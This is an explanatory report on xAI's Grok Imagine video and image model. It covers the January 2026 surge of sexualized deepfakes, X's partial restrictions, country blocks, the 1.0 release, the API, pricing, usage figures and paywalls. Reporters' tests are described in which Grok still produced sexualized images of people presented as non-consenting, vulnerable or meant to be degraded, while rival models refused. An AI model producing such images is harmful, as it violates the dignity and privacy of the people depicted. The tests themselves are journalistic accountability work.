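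The number of images fell sharply after the change. Verified users, who pay for a subscription, had accounted for 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before it, and they accounted for practically all of them afterwards. The rule shut out the users behind the other 78%, but subscribers could continue as before.

X argued that subscribers are easier to trace because they have given payment details. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, objected that people can give false details or use temporary means of payment, and that tracing someone afterwards does not limit the model. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts that had made sexualized pictures of her were already verified. The British government complained that X had merely turned making unlawful images into "a premium service." Nolan (2026) reported all three criticisms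 in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*.

X went further on the evening of January 14, when it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, both through the account and in "Grok in X", but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal," as Kapoor reported. It did not name the jurisdictions, so the rule for "Grok in X" depended on the user's location and X's interpretation of local law. The announcement did not mention the separate app.

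AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10% of the images in the account's public replies by January 13 and 14, down from about half at the turn of the year. The brief does not give the size of the later sample, but the drop is too large to be due to chance in any sample of reasonable size. The drop also began before the announcement, so X had probably already introduced some of the filters. Conger and colleagues found a week later that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

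### What journalists found afterwards

Other parts of Grok had changed much less. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that users could still get Grok to undress people in photos. A Sherwood News journalist without an X subscription could still edit a picture of a person.

On January 26, CBS News asked Grok for pictures of one of its reporters, who had agreed to the test, in a transparent bikini. Grok produced them in the free app and, for verified users, on X. The result was the same from a device in Britain and through simulated connections from Belgium and the United States. The test involved only one person and a handful of attempts, but it shows that the block was not working as people might have expected from X's announcement. It is less clear whether X had broken its promise, because it had never said which countries the block covered.

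Reuters ran the most systematic test, reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They presented the subjects as non-consenting. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced such pictures in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the purpose was to degrade the person.

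A second round on January 27 and 28 succeeded in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%, down from 82% in the first round. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something. If each attempt is treated as independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the test is weak evidence of improvement. It is much stronger evidence that Grok differed from its competitors, because OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts, so the results don't show how Grok handled those requests.

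### The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Three governments blocked access to Grok, starting with Indonesia on January 10. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia followed on January 11. The Philippines announced a block on January 15 and imposed it the next day, citing its laws against child pornography and cybercrime.

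The Philippines, the last country to impose a block, was the first to lift it, on January 21, after xAI promised to remove certain tools that raised concerns about child safety. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X announced additional safeguards. Indonesia restored access on February 1, the day before xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0.

The blocks pressured xAI in a way that public criticism had not, and at least the Philippines got a specific commitment in return. But CBS News and Reuters were still obtaining sexualized pictures from Grok in the week after Malaysia and the Philippines restored access. Neither outlet tested Grok in Southeast Asia, where it may have been under tighter limits.

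### What was still open on February 1

Neither X nor xAI had publicly announced a limit on sexualized pictures of real people made with the separate app or grok.com, which had produced the most explicit material and could also make video. X had not listed the places where its block applied. Neither company had answered Reuters' questions about what, if anything, had changed in the chatbot between the two tests. Britain, the European Union and California were among those investigating, and none of the three had reached a decision.

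The number of people harmed was also unknown, because the studies counted images, and one woman who argued with her harassers could appear in dozens of them.

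## What xAI released on January 28 and February 2, 2026

On January 28, 2026, xAI opened its video model to developers through an API. On February 2, it released Grok Imagine 1.0 to people who use Grok in the app, on grok.com or on X. News articles often treat the two releases as one, but nearly all the test results and prices from that time are for the developers' version, while most people made their videos in an app.

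### Two announcements

xAI's *Release Notes* for developers devote one line to the January release, which brought video generation and a revamped image generator. In its longer announcement, xAI presented the API as a set of tools for making and editing video. Business partners had told the company that quality was not enough "if latency and cost make iteration painful". Latency is the wait between a request and its result. On January 29, xAI advertised the product on X as "the world's fastest, and most powerful video API", as TestingCatalog reported.

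xAI wrote a series of short posts on X about the February release. It called version 1.0 "our biggest leap yet" and listed 10-second videos, 720p resolution and "dramatically better audio". According to Storyboard18 (2026), Musk shared the news, commenting that version 1.0 was "now in wide release". xAI also promised more expressive voices, background music that suits the scene and a "huge leap in prompt following". Users could refine a clip with follow-up instructions instead of starting again. eWeek reported that xAI also recommended the tool for "everyday fun", such as animating old family photos.

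Any user could easily check the length and resolution. xAI published no measurements of the sound or of how well the model followed prompts, so it supported those claims with the sample clips it posted.

### Did the apps and the API run the same model?

xAI did not answer this question in its announcements or release notes. It gave no version number when it introduced the API. It didn't add one later either, although it updated the announcement with ranking data from February 4, two days after version 1.0 came out.

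xAI came closest on February 2. While promoting version 1.0, it pointed out that the platform's "API model" was doing well in the tests of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Storyboard18 reported. Those results were only relevant to version 1.0 if the two models were at least closely related. The names also suggest a connection, since xAI called the next video model in the API grok-imagine-video-1.5, and xAI labels the API's first Grok Imagine image model "1.0".

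DeepLearning.AI's *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* treats the API and app versions as one model, Grok Imagine 1.0. That is probably right, but xAI could have run the model with different settings in each, for example with fewer rounds of noise removal in a free app. Tests of the API are therefore only an approximate guide to what app users got.

### The specifications

| | Grok Imagine 1.0 in the apps | grok-imagine-video in the API |
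|---|---|---|
| Released | February 2, 2026 | January 28, 2026 |
| Longest clip | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Resolution | Up to 720p | 480p or 720p |
| Input | Text, with an optional picture or video | Text, with an optional picture or video |
| Aspect ratios | Several | 16:9, 4:3, 3:2, 1:1, 2:3, 3:4 and 9:16 |
| Sound | Speech, effects and music | Speech, effects and music |

The aspect ratio is the width of the picture relative to its height, so 16:9 fits a television and 9:16 fits a phone held upright. The list in the table comes from TestingCatalog. Ethan He also advertised an extra-wide 20:9 format in a post on January 31. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to the model, does not include 20:9 among the seven ratios on its page *SpaceXSI* (2026). OpenRouter gives the frame rate as 24 frames per second, so the longest clip has 360 frames.

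Grok's 15-second clips were long for the time, but their 720p resolution was low. *Grok Imagine Video vs Sora 2, Veo 3.1*, published by WaveSpeedAI, which resells access to video models, gave the longest clip as 12 seconds for Sora 2 and eight for Veo 3.1. It listed both at 1080p, which has 2.25 times as many pixels as 720p, though Google had in fact just raised Veo's limit to 4K. The lower resolution hardly matters on a phone screen, but a studio making a television advertisement would have to enlarge Grok's output with another tool.

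### One request, step by step

xAI's documentation for developers, *Video Overview*, includes an example video of a crystal-powered rocket taking off from the dunes of Mars. To request the video, the developer's program sends xAI the prompt, the name of the model, a length of 10 seconds, an aspect ratio of 16:9 and a resolution of 720p. It also sends a secret key, which xAI uses to identify the account to bill.

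xAI's server does not reply with a video. It returns an identification number for the job. The program then uses this number to ask whether the video is ready, waits five seconds and asks again. Programmers call this polling. Once the job's status changes to "done", the reply contains a web address, and the program downloads the finished clip from there. If the status is "expired", the program stops and has to submit the request again.

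Polling is more complicated than an ordinary web request, in which the answer comes back over the same connection, but a video can take a minute or more to generate, and any interruption to a single open connection could lose the result. xAI supplies a software library that handles the polling, so developers don't have to write the loop themselves.

The download address is temporary, so the program has to save the file soon. In June 2026, xAI added an option to store finished clips in the developer's space on xAI's servers. Videos are "subject to content policy review", but the documentation gives no details.

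To animate a picture, developers add its web address to the request, and the picture becomes the first frame. xAI's current documentation also covers two functions that were not in the January announcement. Developers can supply reference pictures, which show the model what a person or object should look like without setting the first frame. They can also add two to ten seconds to a clip of up to 15 seconds, continuing from its last frame.

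### Editing existing video

In one of xAI's video editing examples, the instruction is to give a woman a silver necklace. This is harder than adding a necklace to a photo, because the necklace has to move with her in every frame while her face, clothes and the background stay as they were.

The model can add, remove and swap objects, restyle whole scenes, change the color of a product, and turn a black-and-white sketch into a colored animation. xAI also offered a function called "Add Performance", which let users "animate any character" with their own performance. xAI didn't explain it further, but presumably users film themselves and the model makes the character move the same way. The documentation has no separate setting for the function, so developers probably request it through an ordinary editing instruction.

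Editing has a tighter length limit than generation. The source clip can be no longer than 8.7 seconds, and TestingCatalog reported that the edited version keeps the length of the original. A developer who has generated a 15-second clip must therefore cut it in two and edit each half separately, and the two edits may not match.

For many users, editing may matter more than a small gain in picture quality. Without it, someone who dislikes one detail has to regenerate the whole clip, which may also change the parts they liked. HeyGen, one of the partners xAI quoted, said its users could now adjust a clip "instead of completely leaving it to luck". In November 2026, xAI's *Image & Video Overview* still listed grok-imagine-video for video editing, although xAI had newer models for generation.

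### xAI's editing test

To support its claim of a "breakthrough" in editing, xAI showed people two edits of the same clip side by side, one by Grok Imagine and one by a competitor. Overall, the raters preferred Grok Imagine to Kling O1 in 57% of comparisons and to Runway Aleph in 64.1%.

xAI also reported two narrower scores. On following the instruction, Grok Imagine won 53.1% of comparisons with Kling O1 and 57.4% with Aleph. On consistency it won 60.6% and 63.1%. xAI did not define consistency. It could mean that the picture stays stable from frame to frame, or that the parts of the clip that should not change stay the same. Either way, Grok Imagine's advantage was larger there than in doing what the user had asked.

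The clips came from *IVEBench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a public test collection of 600 source videos, each with an editing instruction. The instructions fall into eight categories with 35 subcategories, including changes to objects, style, movement and camera angle. *IVEBench* scores edited videos automatically, using 12 measures of video quality, how well the video follows the instruction and how much of the original it preserves. xAI used human judgments instead, so its percentages cannot be compared with the scores in the paper.

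Chen and colleagues also used human judges to check whether their automatic scores matched people's opinions. After training, 30 participants compared the output of three models on 30 source videos, judging one quality at a time, and could mark a pair as too close to call. xAI did not disclose how many raters it used, who they were, how many clips they compared or whether they knew which model had made which clip. Its percentages add up to 100 in every pair, so it either allowed no ties or left them out.

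The number of comparisons matters most for the smallest lead. If two models are equally good and raters make n independent comparisons, the winning share will normally fall within about 98/√n percentage points of 50%. With one comparison for each of the 600 videos, that margin is four points. The overall results of 57% and 64.1% would be clear wins, but the 53.1% for following instructions could easily be due to chance. Establishing a lead that small would take about 1,000 comparisons.

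xAI may not have used all 600 videos, or may not have used them at full length. A third of them have between 129 and 1,024 frames. At 24 frames per second, the longest would run for about 43 seconds, and the API accepts at most 8.7 seconds for editing. Unless xAI lifted the limit for its own test, it must have shortened the longer videos or left them out. Long clips are where an edit is most likely to drift, so this would have made the test easier for every model that took part.

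In March 2026, the team behind Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on AI models, opened a ranking for video editing. VO3 AI's *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed* reported that grok-imagine-video ranked first, just ahead of Kling o3 Pro. This gives the result some outside support. xAI probably had one of the best editing models of early 2026, although its own test was too poorly documented to prove it.

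### How fast it was

xAI measured speed with ten prompts, which it ran ten times on each model, making 100 clips per model. Each clip was eight seconds long at 720p. The company measured the time from the request until the video was ready, checking once a second, and reported the median, the middle value when all the times are in order. It plotted these times against quality scores in charts that compared Grok Imagine with its rivals.

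In its own tests, Artificial Analysis found that Grok Imagine took an average of 110.1 seconds to generate a video, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Vidu Q2 needed only 39.1 seconds and Kling 2.5 Turbo 89.2, while MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 took 167.1 seconds and Sora 2 Pro 448.4.

One reason the two sets of measurements may differ is the type of average. If nine clips take 30 seconds each and a tenth waits in a queue for ten minutes, the median is 30 seconds but the mean is 87. But this may not explain much here, because the current version of Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* specifies a median over the past three days, and DeepLearning.AI may have used "on average" loosely.

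The clips may also have had different lengths. DeepLearning.AI noted that the clip length for the 110.1-second figure was unspecified. Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* uses five-second clips at 720p where possible, while the firm's current methodology calls for ten seconds at 1080p or the nearest available setting. Artificial Analysis also includes the time to download the finished file, and xAI did not specify whether it did the same.

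xAI tested its own model directly, Veo and Sora through the APIs of Google and OpenAI, and all the other models through fal, a company that hosts models from many developers. Any delay at fal would have made the models tested there look slower than they were.

Demand probably affects speed at least as much as any of this, since requests have to wait when the servers are busy. Launch week may have been unusually slow because many developers were trying the API for the first time. In late November 2026, OpenRouter reported a median of 22.69 seconds for the same model, about a fifth of Artificial Analysis's figure. OpenRouter's other speed figures suggest that its customers were making clips of about five seconds, but short clips alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

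These speed differences matter more when a developer has to see what was wrong with one attempt before making the next. Otherwise, the developer can start ten attempts at once and wait about as long as for one, because xAI accepts up to 70 requests a minute.

### What it cost

xAI's *grok-imagine-video* lists a price of 7 cents per second for 720p video, or $4.20 a minute, and 5 cents per second for 480p. Newsletters quoted the same $4.20 at launch, so the 720p price has not changed since.

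Users rarely get what they want on the first try. Suppose an advertiser makes ten attempts at a 10-second clip. That is 100 seconds of video, which costs 100 × $0.07 = $7 with Grok Imagine. The Rundown AI's *xAI's Grok Imagine climbs the leaderboards* gave the prices of the two best-known rivals as $12 a minute for Veo 3.1 and $30 for Sora 2 Pro, so the same amount of video would cost $20 or $50. (Veo makes no more than eight seconds at a time, so its ten attempts would really be somewhat shorter or need an extension.)

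The comparison used expensive models. WaveSpeedAI listed the standard version of Sora 2 at about 50 cents for five seconds, and ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro, which also makes sound, at 13 to 26 cents.

| Model | Price per minute | Ten attempts at 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | $1.56 to $3.12 | $2.60 to $5.20 |
| Grok Imagine, 480p | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Grok Imagine, 720p | $4.20 | $7.00 |
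| Sora 2 | About $6 | About $10 |
| Veo 3.1 | $12 | $20 |
| Sora 2 Pro | $30 | $50 |

Grok Imagine was therefore cheap but not the cheapest. Kling 2.5 Turbo cost the same $4.20 a minute and came without sound.

Some websites give Grok Imagine's price as 5 cents a second, or $3 a minute, which is usually the price for 480p. fal's *Grok Imagine Video* lists the same prices as xAI at both resolutions, and its main example, a six-second clip for 30 cents, is at 480p. OpenRouter advertises the model as "from $0.05/second". WaveSpeedAI, however, listed a five-second clip at 720p for 25 cents, when xAI would charge 35. It may have offered a discount or listed the 480p price under 720p by mistake.

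xAI also charges for what users put in, at a fifth of a cent per picture and 1 cent per second of video. Starting all ten attempts from a photo would add only 2 cents to the $7. Editing the longest permitted clip, 8.7 seconds, costs about 70 cents at 720p, roughly the same as generating a new 10-second one.

### First reviews

xAI promoted the release with work by people close to it. Dogan Ural, the company's "creative ambassador", made a 50-second film in which an android wakes up, flies over a landscape and plays the cello to a large audience. Another user made a cartoon of nearly a minute about a man spending a day at home. TechSpot (2026) described both and noted that the second user had combined several AI tools. The films show that a patient user could keep characters and settings consistent across many short clips. They don't show how many failed attempts the makers threw away.

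Oliver Campbell of the video game company Capcom was more candid after putting a cartoon character into a fast, realistic scene. Campbell was impressed that the model could maintain the mixture of styles, but added, "I find that it gets very messy at 10 seconds." This is one user's report on one difficult type of scene, but the problem appeared at the 10-second length that xAI was advertising as new.

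Reviewers disagreed about how well the model handled speech. xAI had posted two clips of talking characters to demonstrate the improved sound, but TechSpot thought they showed that lip-syncing was still a problem. *Grok Imagine by xAI*, a review on the website of the AI image service getimg.ai, praised the model's "impressive lip-syncing" and natural dialogue. The review also found the motion consistent and the camera steady, and recommended the model for storyboards because it followed instructions for pans and zooms. TechSpot's criticism deserves more weight because TechSpot had nothing to sell and was judging clips that xAI had picked.

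The partners xAI quoted all praised the model, but they were also building it into their own products, so their enthusiasm is to be expected. ComfyUI, which makes software for building image and video workflows, liked the model's retro anime and cyberpunk styles. Flora, a design tool, considered it "a great fit" for early creative exploration, which is a narrower endorsement than recommending it for finished work.

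Two days after the API opened, The Rundown AI wrote that the low price could make Grok Imagine the default choice for people who need many attempts, "if the quality holds up at scale".

Social Media Today (2026) was the most skeptical. It granted that paying users might get some impressive-looking clips, but questioned the timing of the release because investigations into Grok's sexualized images were still under way. It also doubted that the tool would be much use to people without storytelling skill, because writing and filmmaking take years of practice, though that objection applies to every video generator.

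None of these reviewers tested the model systematically. OpenRouter later ran the same prompts on grok-imagine-video and more than two dozen other models, many of them probably newer. Grok Imagine tied for first at keeping a shop sign legible as the camera approached and at keeping a woman's clothes the same after she walked behind a pillar. It ranked 27th of 28 at making a traffic light change from red to green to amber, and tied for 25th of 27 at animating only the steam above a coffee mug. One prompt per skill is weak evidence, but the results suggest that the model was better at preserving how things look than at following an exact sequence of events.

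## How much Grok Imagine was used, and who could use it

When xAI announced version 1.0 on February 2, 2026, it wrote that Imagine had generated "1.245 billion videos in the last 30 days alone." Those 30 days began around January 3, so people made practically all of these videos with earlier versions, and the figure doesn't measure how popular version 1.0 became. In *xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 ships 720p video generation* (2026), the tech site The Biggish mistook the figure for the output of the product's first 30 days, although Grok Imagine had been out since August 2025.

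### What the number amounts to

Generating 1.245 billion videos in 30 days works out to an average of 41.5 million a day, or about 480 a second. xAI didn't say how long the videos were. If each ran six seconds, the usual length in earlier versions, they would total about 2.1 million hours, or roughly 237 years, of footage.

At the API's list price of 7 cents per second for 720p, the same amount of video would cost a developer about $520 million (about $370 million at the 480p price). This gives a sense of scale, but it isn't xAI's revenue or spending. App users paid a flat monthly fee or nothing. Three months of video at that rate and price would cost almost $1.6 billion, while SpaceX's whole AI unit, including X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The cost to xAI is unknown, because it ran the model on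 its own computers and has not published what a clip costs to make.

The number is physically plausible. If a clip took five seconds to generate, as Influencer Marketing Hub reported for version 0.9, about 2,400 clips were being generated at any moment. If each clip used eight chips, and each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the total would be about 29 megawatts. SpaceX's *DRS*, a confidential draft of its stock-market filing, lists the capacity of its AI computing centers as 0.7 gigawatts, about 24 times as much.

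### What xAI left out

xAI did not disclose how many people made the videos. SpaceX later published a rough upper limit in its *S-1/A* (2026), the June version of its filing for selling shares to the public. About 89 million people a month used Grok's AI features in December 2025, and 117 million in March 2026. Spread over 117 million people, 1.245 billion videos is about 11 each. But many of them probably only asked the chatbot questions. If one in ten made videos, the average was more than 100 a month.

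It is also unclear what counted as a video. The total of 1.245 billion may include clips that the app made automatically, or several versions from a single request. It presumably also includes attempts that users discarded. If users discarded nine videos for every one they kept, they kept about 125 million.

xAI also did not reveal how much of this use was free. SpaceX had just over five million subscribers to X and Grok at the end of 2025. If they had made all the videos, they would have averaged nearly 250 each that month, and many were paying for something else, such as a checkmark on X. Free users therefore probably made a large share of the videos, but xAI has not published enough for a better estimate.

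### Earlier and later counts

In August 2025, Musk boasted that users had made 34 million images since the product's launch. On January 25, 2026, the Grok account on X reported more than 5.5 billion images in 30 days, according to Blockchain News' *Grok Imagine Surpasses 5.5 Billion AI Images Generated in 30 Days* (2026). At that rate, users made 34 million images in under five hours. The account's posts are not always reliable, but later figures make this one plausible.

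In its June filing, SpaceX told investors that Imagine had produced an average of about 10 billion images and over 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026. This is the best evidence available, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document. But SpaceX, like xAI before it, didn't explain how it counted them.

If both companies counted videos the same way, use grew quickly after the release. More than 2 billion videos a month is more than 6 billion for the quarter. At the rate xAI announced, January accounts for about 1.3 billion of those. That leaves at least 4.7 billion for February and March, or about 2.35 billion a month, nearly double the January level. The new version probably helped, but Grok was also gaining users, and the total may include videos developers made through the API.

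Both sets of figures have roughly four or five images for every video. This fits how the app worked, at least in its first version, when a user got a set of stills and picked one to animate. So a good part of the 10 billion images a month may have been stills that nobody picked.

Google and OpenAI don't appear to have published monthly counts for Veo and Sora, so these figures can't show which of the three products people used most.

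### The overlap with the January misuse

The 30-day period began during the surge of sexualized images on X. On the day of the release, Social Media Today asked how many of the 1.245 billion videos were "adult in nature" and how many showed people who would not have agreed to appear in them, but xAI published no breakdown.

Some of the videos almost certainly showed people in sexual scenes without their consent, since AI Forensics was still finding explicit Grok Imagine videos in January. But the percentages from that month's studies can't be applied to the total, because researchers calculated them from still images in the Grok account's public replies, which were a tiny part of what Grok produced. The account posted about 4.4 million images in nine days. If Grok Imagine was making 5.5 billion images every 30 days, it made about 1.65 billion in nine days, and the public replies were less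 than 0.3% of that.

The other 99.7% could have been less explicit than the public replies, or more explicit, like the items AI Forensics recovered from the app. Even 0.1% of the total would be more than a million videos in a month.

There is also too little evidence to conclude that the scandal produced the traffic. xAI gave no daily figures, and use apparently rose further in February and March, after X had restricted what the Grok account would do with photos of real people. That later rise is only weak evidence that other uses drove the growth, because the restrictions barely affected the separate app.

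### Plans and limits at the release

People could use Grok Imagine through a free account, an X or SuperGrok subscription, or the API. Most of the information about limits comes from news sites, bloggers and users, and it conflicts.

The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC (2026) reported that the free version limited clips to six seconds. Iago Mussel, the head of a software company, wrote in *Grok Just Locked Its Best Features Behind a Paywall* (2026) that free users got 15 to 20 generations per period before March 19. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* listed the product as free for "X Basic and Premium users", with longer videos for Premium. Premium costs money and Basic is also the name of a cheap paid plan on X, so the article probably meant that neither group paid extra.

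The prices come from several dates. The January price of X Premium is from The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, and a later price for Premium+ is from AI Tools Atlas (2026). The two SuperGrok prices are from a customer's May complaint, published in Novak's *I Want Everything Completely Uncensored* (2026). Users reported the Premium+ and SuperGrok quotas in March, according to CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury*, so these quotas may be lower than those at release.

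| Plan | Price | Longest clip | Resolution | Limit on the number of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 6 seconds (February 2026) | Not documented | 15 to 20 generations per period, images possibly included (before March 19, 2026) |
| X Basic | Not documented | Shorter than with Premium (at release) | Not documented | Not documented |
| X Premium | From $8 a month (January 2026) | 10 seconds (February 2026) | Up to 720p (February 2026) | About 10 a day at 720p or 200 at 480p (February 2, 2026) |
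| X Premium+ | $35 a month (August 2025), $40 (by June 2026) | 10 seconds (February 2026) | Up to 720p (February 2026) | About 10 every 8 hours (March 2026) |
| SuperGrok | $30 a month (August 2025 and May 2026) | 10 seconds (February 2026) | Up to 720p (February 2026) | About 10 every 8 hours (March 2026) |
| Higher SuperGrok tier | $300 a month (May 2026) | 10 seconds (February 2026) | Up to 720p (February 2026) | More than SuperGrok, number not documented (May 2026) |
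| API | $4.20 per minute of video at 720p, $3 at 480p (2026) | 15 seconds (January 2026) | 480p or 720p (January 2026) | 70 requests a minute (2026) |

The X Premium quota is the least certain entry because it comes from The Biggish, which gave no source for it and got other things wrong. The quota supposedly allowed 20 times as many clips at 480p as at 720p, although the API price differs by a factor of only 1.4. But some SuperGrok users complained in March of an 80% cut. If that cut left them with 10 clips every eight hours, or 30 a day, they had been getting about 150 a day before it, which is not far from the quota's 200.

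The exact limits are unclear, but they were generous compared with the API. A developer would pay $7 a day, or $210 a month, to make ten 10-second clips daily at 720p, while an X Premium subscriber could apparently get them for $8 a month. Most subscribers surely used far less than their quota, but the heaviest users must have been expensive to serve.

### The end of free access

According to Mussel, free access ended on March 19, 2026, without a blog post or a warning. Free users who opened Imagine then saw a message asking them to subscribe. CTech reported that even people with new accounts hit the paywall before making a single picture. One user complained on X that the tool had allowed limited free use a day or two earlier, and asked for three to five free videos a day. Others wrote that people outside the United States could hardly get in without a VPN, which hides a user's location.

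This affected most of Grok's users. In an article on the SpaceX filing, Social Media Today (2026) reported about 4.4 million subscribers to X Premium and Premium+ and 1.9 million to the SuperGrok plans. Together, these subscriptions equal about 5% of the 117 million people who used Grok's AI features in March. It is unknown how many of the other 95% had ever made a video.

Paying customers were also angry, because xAI had apparently cut their quotas during the same days. Some threatened to cancel and move to Sora, but OpenAI announced the following week that it was ending Sora.

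At first, the only explanations were automatic replies from the Grok account, which apologized for a "video quota glitch" that had counted failed attempts against users' limits, blamed high demand and promised fixes. The Biggish had reported in February that failed attempts counted toward the limits, so if this was a glitch, it had lasted more than six weeks.

An xAI employee then confirmed on X that Imagine would be for paying users only "in the near term", and gave no date for a return to free use. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) reported this on March 24 and attributed it to user growth. It also noted that Musk had described free access as a limited-time offer. LatestLY rated the story three out of five for reliability because it had no official confirmation. The headline mentions only SuperGrok, but CTech quoted a user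 who had found that X Premium subscribers still had access.

Most Reddit users thought instead that xAI wanted to push people into subscriptions, and many pointed to deepfakes and the recent lawsuits. The official reason is consistent with SpaceX's figures, which imply that people were making nearly twice as many videos as in January. But xAI could also have had a commercial motive, because growth in free use raises costs without raising revenue. There is no good evidence that misuse was the reason. In January, X had tried to curb misuse by putting picture requests to the Grok account behind a paywall, and when it tightened the rules a few days later, it announced what it was doing.

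xAI was not losing interest in video. On March 25, after OpenAI's announcement, Musk promised that the next version of Grok Imagine would be "epic" and wrote, "We are doubling down," according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026).

It is unknown how much the paywall reduced use. SpaceX's average covers January to March, and only about the last 12 days came after the change.

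### Complaints about limits and moderation

Novak used a freedom of information request to obtain complaints about Grok sent to the Federal Trade Commission. The agency had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153. Many were about difficulty canceling subscriptions or shrinking limits, and the phrase "bait and switch" came up repeatedly.

A May 2026 complaint from Minnesota describes a customer who tried SuperGrok for three days, found $30 a month too expensive and went to cancel. xAI then offered three months for $30 in total. Over the next couple of weeks, the number of videos the customer could make fell. xAI also offered the $300 plan at $99 a month for three months, with more videos per day, but the customer declined. The filters then began to block nearly every video request, including exact repeats of requests that had worked before.

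The customer wondered whether this was a punishment for refusing the upgrade but had no evidence for it. A general tightening of the filters is more likely, as the customer found many people on Reddit with the same problem at the same time. The customer repeated old requests with the same picture and words, so the complaint is better evidence of a change than a general impression would be, but it doesn't show whether the blocked videos were harmless.

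Other people complained about too much moderation or too little. A user in Texas wanted to make explicit deepfakes without any censorship. Another person claimed that Grok had produced disturbing pictures and videos unprompted, including one of a child being harmed. Novak could not verify the complaints, because the agency had removed personal details, and xAI did not answer questions about them. People who complain to a regulator are not typical customers, so the 153 complaints can't show how common these problems were.

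### Access since then

Some websites still described Imagine as free after March. One was AI Tools Atlas, whose page was online in June. The page also described the videos as six-second clips made from stills, so the text was probably written before the paywall.

On October 12, 2026, the company, by then called SpaceXSI, introduced a combined subscription for Grok, X and the programming tool Cursor. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists these plans:

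| Plan | Price per month | Included use of Grok models |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited |
| Plus | $8 | Base amount |
| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus |

Ultra gives twice as much use per dollar as Plus. The new Premium plan replaced SuperGrok, X Premium+ and Cursor Pro, which had cost $90 together. Existing subscribers to SuperGrok or X Premium could keep their old plan and price.

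In the announcement, SpaceXSI did not state how many videos each plan allows, or any limits on their length or resolution. Each subscriber has one allowance shared between Grok and Cursor, but the company did not explain whether video counts toward it or, if so, how much each video uses.

It was also unclear about free video. The free plan includes "daily access to Grok", which might mean only the chatbot. A day later, 24matins' *Grok* (2026), a French guide to the free and paid versions, listed image and video generation among the features that a subscription unlocks. By then, almost seven months had passed since the "near term" statement.

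Users of Grok Bot, SpaceXSI's service for delegating work to AI agents, soon had their limits cut too. Musk attributed the cuts to unsustainable costs, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). He was not talking about Imagine, but unsustainable costs would explain the March cuts at least as well as a glitch does.

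## Whether Grok Imagine beat Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 on the leaderboards

When xAI opened its video model to developers, Artificial Analysis ranked it first at making video from text. Arena, another large voting site, ranked it fourth and then sixth, behind Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro. Both sites ranked it first at animating a picture, though its lead on Arena shrank to one point later in February. Much of the disagreement comes from sound, because Arena's voters could hear the clips and Artificial Analysis's voters at the time almost certainly couldn't.

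### How votes become a rating

On Arena, a user enters a prompt, with or without a picture, and votes for the better of two clips from anonymous models. Artificial Analysis supplies the prompts itself and shows each voter two clips made from the same prompt, in random order and without the models' names.

In *Beyond Time Shifts*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare AI-generated soundtracks in pairs because the researchers expected wide disagreement if judges scored a flawed clip on its own.

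Artificial Analysis turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. Arena uses the same method on other leaderboards and reports its video scores on the same type of scale. The method gives every video model a strength, s, and assumes that model A wins a share s_A / (s_A + s_B) of its votes against model B. A computer then finds the strengths that fit all the votes best. The published rating is the strength on a logarithmic scale, with s = 10^(rating/400). If A and B stand for the two ratings, A's expected share of wins is:

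1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

In February 2026, Arena rated Grok Imagine 1357 in text-to-video, 13 points behind the standard version of Veo 3.1 at 1370. At that gap, Grok Imagine would be expected to win about 48% of votes between the two, a difference that few users would notice. By comparison, a model that is 100 points behind wins 36% of votes, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%.

The method can compare two models even if voters never see them side by side. If Grok Imagine wins 64% of its votes against a third model and Veo 3.1 wins 66% against the same one, the formula rates Veo 3.1 about 15 points higher. This assumes that a single number can describe how good a model is. The assumption fails if, for example, one model makes better cartoons and the other better dialogue, in which case the ratings depend on what people ask for.

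Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because each site sets its own zero point. Grok Imagine's 1357 on Arena therefore can't be compared with the 1078 it later had on one of Artificial Analysis's rankings.

### The rankings at release

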